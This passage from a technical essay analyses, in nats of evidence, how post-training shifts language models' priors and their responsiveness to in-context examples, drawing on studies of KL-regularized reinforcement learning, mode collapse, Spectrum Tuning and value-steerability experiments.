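The exponent cannot fix the other failures, because the formula takes into account only the number of examples. It gives the same prediction when the same examples are reordered, and the same prediction for ten distinct arguments as for ten paraphrases of one. The formula also doesn't specify how to combine examples for and against. With γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, nine examples in favour provide 4.5 nats and four against provide 3, so subtracting the nats leaves 1.5. Subtracting the examples first leaves five in favour, which provide 3.4 nats.

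Other parameters can describe the effect of order. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) weights each piece of evidence by an exponential function of its position, and the sign of the parameter determines whether recent or early evidence gets more weight. This weighting could fit the coin flips in one model and the documents in another, but it would need a different parameter value for each and still could not distinguish agreement from criticism.

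Kumaran and colleagues handled that difference by fitting separate weights for agreeing and opposing advice, with the first answer visible or hidden. These weights improved their regression's predictions of Gemma's confidence. The regression was fitted to trivia questions, but it also predicted confidence closely on mathematics problems. The deviations are therefore regular enough to help prediction. But a user would need a table of weights for different situations as well as the number of nats in the text.

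### Errors small enough to ignore

An error of 0.25 nats can change a probability by at most six percentage points, so a user can ignore the order effects of 0.14 and 0.23 nats and the addition error that remained after Igoe and colleagues' reinforcement learning. Qwen3's original error of 1.74 nats is too large to ignore, because it can change a probability by as much as 41 points. Defaults of 0.01 and 0.4 are 4.19 nats apart, so despite an error of that size, a user could usually tell which default is harder to move, but not how much harder.

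A constant overreaction would do little harm, because if a model treated every nat of evidence as two, a user would need half as many. The more serious errors have no constant conversion factor. The factor differs between opposing and agreeing advice, and for a coin toss it can fall to zero when the toss continues an existing line. Naphade counted changed answers rather than measuring log odds, so the size of the error from repetition is unknown in nats. In principle, a user who counted ten copies of a one-nat argument as ten separate arguments would overestimate the evidence by nine nats.

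Reasoning helps with some of these errors, although the evidence is mixed. In Naphade's experiment, step-by-step reasoning changed the probabilities by less than half a percentage point. But the prompt put the reasoning after the answer, so the model may have been justifying an answer it had already given. In the coin-toss experiments by Li and colleagues, models came close to the correct weight when they wrote out the counts. Most requests to a chat assistant have no such total to write down and reuse, so this may not work for a persona or a writing style.

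## Does post-training change only the starting point?

Post-training could make a behaviour harder to bring out in two ways. It could lower the behaviour's prior odds, so the user has to supply a fixed number of extra nats. It could also reduce the number of nats each example or instruction adds. If only the prior odds change, someone could measure the gap once and allow for it in every prompt. If each example or instruction also adds fewer nats, the number of extra examples or instructions needed grows with the size of the change the user wants.

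### Parallel and diverging lines

Suppose, with invented figures, that a behaviour has prior log odds of −2 in a pretrained model and that each example adds 1 nat. Post-training might lower the prior log odds by 4 nats, reduce the amount each example adds to a third of a nat, or do both. The table shows the log odds in each case.

| Examples | Pretrained model | Lower prior | Lower exchange rate | Both |
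|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 | −1.3 | −5.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 12 | 10 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| 18 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

On a graph of log odds against the number of examples, a lower prior gives a line parallel to the pretrained model's and 4 nats below it. A lower exchange rate gives a line that starts at the same point but rises more slowly. If later examples add less, as in the formula by Bigelow and colleagues, the lines curve, but the vertical gap still stays constant with a lower prior and widens with a lower exchange rate.

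With either a lower prior or a lower exchange rate alone, the model reaches even chances after six examples, so an experimenter cannot distinguish the two changes by counting the examples needed to change an answer. But reaching a probability of 99% takes 11 examples with the lower prior and 20 with the lower exchange rate. The experimenter therefore has to measure log odds at several context lengths.

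### How a reward gap becomes a deficit in nats

The exponential tilt from the control view gives a formula for the lower prior. Let p₀ be the model before training, p* the ideal trained model and β, the inverse temperature, one divided by the price of a nat. Take two groups of answers, A and B, and suppose that every answer in A earns Δ more reward than every answer in B. Dividing one group's total probability by the other's cancels the normalising constant and leaves

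p*(A)/p*(B) = [p₀(A)/p₀(B)] × exp(βΔ).

Training therefore adds βΔ nats to the log odds of A, so a user who wants B must supply βΔ more nats of evidence. Dierking and colleagues note that if rewards vary within the groups, the log odds rise by at least βΔ, where Δ is now the smallest reward gap between an answer in A and one in B.

A large β turns small differences in reward into large deficits. Some of the reward models in their experiments learned from unanimous judgements, and others from judgements split 55 to 45. On questions about authority, the median reward gap between the two sides was 0.42 for one model trained on unanimous judgements and 0.01 for its 55/45 counterpart. At β = 20, these gaps would add 8.4 and 0.2 nats to the deficit. At β = 1,000, even the 0.01 gap would add 10 nats, more than the 6.91 nats in the vegan's instruction.

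The KL penalty does little to protect a minority answer. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that when the reward is either 1 or 0, the divergence is given by the minimum-shift formula from the control view. Suppose a pretrained model gives the rewarded behaviour a probability of 0.9 and the alternative 0.1. Cutting the alternative to 0.0001 lowers its log odds by 7.0 but causes a divergence of only 0.10 nats. The divergence is small because it is averaged over the trained model's answers, which almost never include the alternative.

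The formula also shows when the lines should be parallel. It applies separately to every prompt, including prompts that already contain steering examples. If the reward gap is the same in every context, the trained model's log odds are lower by βΔ after any number of examples, and each example adds as much as it did before training. If the reward goes to whichever answer the user asked for, the gap changes sign with the request and training makes steering easier. But the formula describes the ideal result on the prompts that training covers. Real training adjusts one set of weights on a limited set of prompts, and its effect on other prompts can only be found by experiment.

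### Why training narrows the answers

The same formula explains some of the loss of variety that follows reinforcement learning. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces this loss to the objective itself. A weak penalty leaves effectively one answer when rewards differ. When two good answers earn the same reward, the tilt preserves the original ratio of their probabilities, so the rarer one stays rare relative to the other however weak the penalty is.

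GX-Chen and colleagues correct this by giving extra reward to good answers that the original model rarely produced. An answer that was originally a hundred times less likely than another needs an extra reward of ln(100)/β to become equally likely at the optimum. In their experiments with language models and models that design molecules, the change made outputs more varied without lowering their quality.

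In practice, training can change the relative odds of two outputs even when they earn the same reward. Dymetman's toy model writes three symbols, each a 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward if the first and last match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses the last symbol knowing only the middle one, so the easiest way to match the first is to write the same symbol all three times. At β = 5, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 100 it puts 99.6% on 000 alone. Its entropy falls from about 3.1 nats to 0.04, while the ideal distribution, which this model cannot represent, has an entropy of 2.0. All nine sequences earn the same reward, so exp(βΔ) predicts no change in their relative odds.

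Other work defends the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximising expected reward and describes strong KL penalties as a common way to limit it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety keeps falling without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' account, since a penalty can limit how far a model changes and still be too weak to preserve several answers.

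Reinforcement learning is not always the main cause of lost variety either. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 through several versions of post-training. On 15 tasks, they measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text from two other models removed 62% of the pretrained model's variety. A version with broader training data lost 38% at this stage and another 23 percentage points during DPO. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model preserved 93%.

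Some of this narrowing is desirable, because removing wrong answers also reduces variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that the share due to removing errors varied widely between tasks. Their measure also describes only the model's default behavior. A model that gives 16 similar answers has a confident starting point, but it might still change its answer easily when the context calls for it.

### Pretrained and tuned models side by side

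Arora and colleagues tested whether post-training changes only the prior by comparing the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. They filled the context with examples of a behaviour and fitted their Bayesian law to each model's learning curve. The behaviours included compliance with harmful requests and several undesirable personality traits. Instruction tuning lowered the prior probability of these behaviours, but with enough examples the fitted probability of the demonstrated task still approached one. They conclude that instruction tuning changed only the prior and left the model's knowledge of each task intact.

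The fact that the probability approaches one is only weak evidence that post-training changes just the starting point. Under the paper's law, the log odds eventually pass any threshold as long as each example favours the behaviour at all. If post-training cut the exchange rate (the log odds gained per example) to a third, the model would still reach the same threshold from the same starting point, but it would need three times as many examples. The result shows that the exchange rate stayed above zero, but it doesn't show whether post-training lowered it.

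Their experiments with small models are more informative because they controlled both the pretraining and the amount of post-training. The researchers pretrained the models on five artificial sources of text, then fine-tuned them on one. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but had little effect on what the models had learned about each source. Past a certain amount, which was higher for larger models, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source. With heavier fine-tuning, the models also became worse at predicting text from the other four. DPO did broader damage. It lowered the probabilities of correct continuations even for the favoured source, and as DPO training continued, all the fitted curves matched the models less well.

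When post-training weakens a model's knowledge of a task, each example provides less evidence for that task. In the earlier Bayesian example, a typical answer had a probability of 0.9 under the demonstrated task and 0.3 under the alternative, so each example provided 1.10 nats. If post-training reduces 0.9 to 0.6, each example provides only 0.69 nats, and no number of examples can raise the probability of a matching answer above 0.6. So in these small models, light post-training mostly moved the starting point, while heavy post-training also reduced the effect of each example.

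Tests with false statements give less clear results. Du and colleagues found that pretrained models generally followed a false claim in the context at least as often as their tuned versions. Qwen3-8B was an exception, whose tuned version agreed with the context 18.1% more. Dierking and colleagues cite an earlier study by Goyal and colleagues in which reliance on such claims rose and then fell during instruction tuning. Testing a single claim gives only one point on the curve, so a lower rate of agreement could come from a stronger prior for the stored fact or from a weaker response to the claim.

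### Learning less from examples

Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks that require learning something new from the context. In a typical task, the model saw one person's answers to several survey questions and had to predict that person's next answer. To give the tuned models a fair chance, they tried three prompt formats and kept the best result.

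Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot responses a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training optimises. In the same experiment on eight ordinary capability benchmarks, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models could still use examples to carry out familiar tasks, but they were worse at using them to learn about a particular person or source.

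The researchers also measured log loss, the average surprisal of the correct answer. The table shows the results for individual answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

| Model | Log loss, pretrained (nats) | Log loss, tuned (nats) | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.50 | 4.10 | 42.1% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.74 | 4.35 | 41.1% | 40.6% |
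| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.57 | 1.76 | 41.6% | 39.4% |

Gemma's accuracy hardly changed, but the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's real answers fell from 22% to 1.7%. If the tuned model was almost certain whenever it was right, its surprisal when it was wrong averaged about 6.9 nats, equivalent to a probability of 0.1%. An information measure can therefore show a large loss even when the model's top choice is nearly as good as before, and that loss matters to users whose answer is not the top choice.

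High log loss alone doesn't show that the examples counted for less. Lowering the sampling temperature would also increase the loss on confident mistakes without changing the top choice, but it would make each example move the log odds further. This kind of overconfidence probably explains part of Gemma's result, since the average gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from 0.015 to 0.223.

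A change of temperature could not have caused the drops in accuracy, but a stronger prior or a lower exchange rate could have. The reported scores average over different numbers of examples, so they don't show how accuracy changes as examples are added. Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes: very strong priors that are hard to override with examples, too much training on tasks with one right answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks.

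### Training a model to update

Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, starts from the pretrained model and trains it directly to learn from context:

1. Choose a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers, and write a description followed by examples in random order. Leave out the description in a fifth of cases.
2. Have the model predict each answer in turn, using the description and the examples before it.
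3. Adjust the weights according to the errors on the answers only, ignoring the text of the description and the questions.

When the model predicts the first answer, its context contains only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. For later answers, it does best by updating on the earlier ones. The training therefore rewards both an appropriately uncertain default and a good response to evidence.

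On data sources not used in training, the method gave lower log loss than the pretrained models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was about the same in ten, higher in three and lower in two. For Gemma on the World Values Survey, log loss was 1.36 and accuracy was 42.6%. The method also restored variety. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, 100 attempts by Gemma produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary tuned version.

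The method mostly preserves the pretrained model's abilities and sometimes improves them. The resulting models generally do worse than ordinary tuned models on standard capability tests and often miss precise requirements such as "in five words", so they can't fully replace a chat assistant.

When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to models that had already been instruction-tuned, average multiple-choice log loss fell from 2.62 times the standard Spectrum Tuning result to 1.08 times. The ability to learn from context was therefore either still largely present in the instruction-tuned weights or easy to relearn.

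### Training toward one side of a disagreement

Commercial post-training combines many aims, so it is hard to tell what causes a loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues isolated one possible cause by training models to favour one side of a disagreement over values. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. The questions cover six dimensions: acceptance of authority, individualism versus collectivism, tolerance of uncertainty, competition versus care, long-term versus short-term thinking, and indulgence versus restraint.

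For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, making twelve training runs. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They held back about half of the questions for testing, including all those about work and family, and measured three things:

- The default is the share of questions on which the model prefers the trained side when the prompt names no perspective.
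- Steerability is the share on which it follows an instruction to take either side. It has to succeed in both directions.
- Recognition is the share on which it can tell which answer expresses each side. Again, it has to be right about both.

The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1 on the held-out questions. The last row is for a later repair, in which the researchers trained the fine-tuned models only on recognition questions.

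| Stage | Default on the trained side | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Steerability fell to 27% after only 48 of more than 1,300 updates. It fell just as much on questions about work and family, so the models had learned to favour one side in general rather than just memorising answers. When steering failed, they chose the trained side whichever side the instruction named.

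In the DPO runs, GPT-4.1 mini's default, meaning its preferred answers to neutral questions, moved almost completely to the trained side at every training strength. But steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest strength (β = 0.5) and fell below 25% at the strongest (β = 20). Someone who looked only at the defaults would have seen almost no difference between these models.

The RLHF results were less consistent. In multiple-choice tests, steerability fell faster when the KL penalty was weaker, as the formula suggests. When Llama answered in its own words, the loss of steerability depended mainly on how long it had been trained. The models with the strongest penalties ended up among the hardest to steer, which a deficit of βΔ nats alone cannot explain.

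### A fixed bias or a weaker response?

Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model that can't recognize which answer fits the requested perspective from one that recognizes it but doesn't give it. Most steering failures occurred on questions where recognition also failed, so they conclude that the loss of steerability came mainly from failed recognition. This looks like a fall in the exchange rate, since an instruction has little effect on a model that can't connect it to an answer.

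But a very large fixed bias could produce the same scores. A model that guessed at random would pass a two-direction test 25% of the time. Llama scored 0.9% on steerability and 11% on recognition, both below that rate, so it must often have picked the same answer for both descriptions. If training added a large constant to the log odds of the trained answer in every kind of question, the model would fail both tests even if instructions moved its log odds as far as before.

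The same experiment could separate the two explanations. Suppose that, before training, the log odds of one side are +3 when the instruction asks for that side and −3 when it asks for the other, a difference of 6 nats. If training adds a constant 8 nats, the log odds become +11 and +5, and the difference is still 6. If they instead become +5.5 and +4.5, the difference shrinks to 1, so the instructions have lost most of their effect. Steerability is zero in both cases because it depends only on which answer is more probable, and the model now favors the trained side under both instructions.

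The free-text results are a rough version of this test. A second model rated Llama's answers on a seven-point scale between the two sides. Before training, opposite instructions moved the average answers 4.6 points apart. After fine-tuning, the difference was still 3.7 points, and when Llama was instructed to take the side opposite the trained one, its answers still leaned toward that side on average. Some of the decrease may come from the limits of the scale, because answers on the trained side were already close to its end. The instructions therefore kept most of their effect in free text, and a fixed bias probably accounts for much of the multiple-choice collapse.

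### Restoring steerability without changing the default

Recognition training included no steering instructions, yet it raised steerability from almost zero to over 90% within a few updates. The default answer stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. In free text, the repaired models followed instructions slightly better than the original Llama.

Two models can therefore prefer the same answer to most neutral questions and still differ greatly in how much evidence a user needs to steer them. Measuring the default in log odds might predict this better, because a preference of 60% and one of 99.99% count as the same default in this experiment. Recognition training does seem to have loosened the preference. The average free-text default moved from 6.1 to 5.4 on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, and in one of the twelve runs the default stayed on the trained side for only 35%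 of questions.

Dierking and colleagues caution that recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly, so some of the improvement may be transfer between two closely related tasks. The improvement therefore does not prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability. A replication with political survey questions also weakens the link between the two, because fine-tuning toward one group's views lowered steerability from 46% to 31% even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, and it left the default on the trained side for 90% of questions.

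They also propose a way to limit the deficit during training. It adds a second penalty, for departing from a chosen mix of perspectives, and a parameter η sets how weak this penalty is. Suppose the target share of the favoured perspective is t and it always earns Δ more reward than the other. As β grows, the odds in its favour then approach

[t/(1 − t)] × exp(ηΔ).

The odds no longer grow without limit. With an even target mix, η = 1 and a reward gap of 0.42, the favoured side's advantage levels off at 0.42 nats, compared with 42 nats under ordinary RLHF at β = 100. In a preliminary test on two pairs of dimensions, a practical version of the method moved the default toward the rewarded side of one dimension and brought the mix of views on the other closer to its target. It is not yet known whether models trained this way are also easier to steer.
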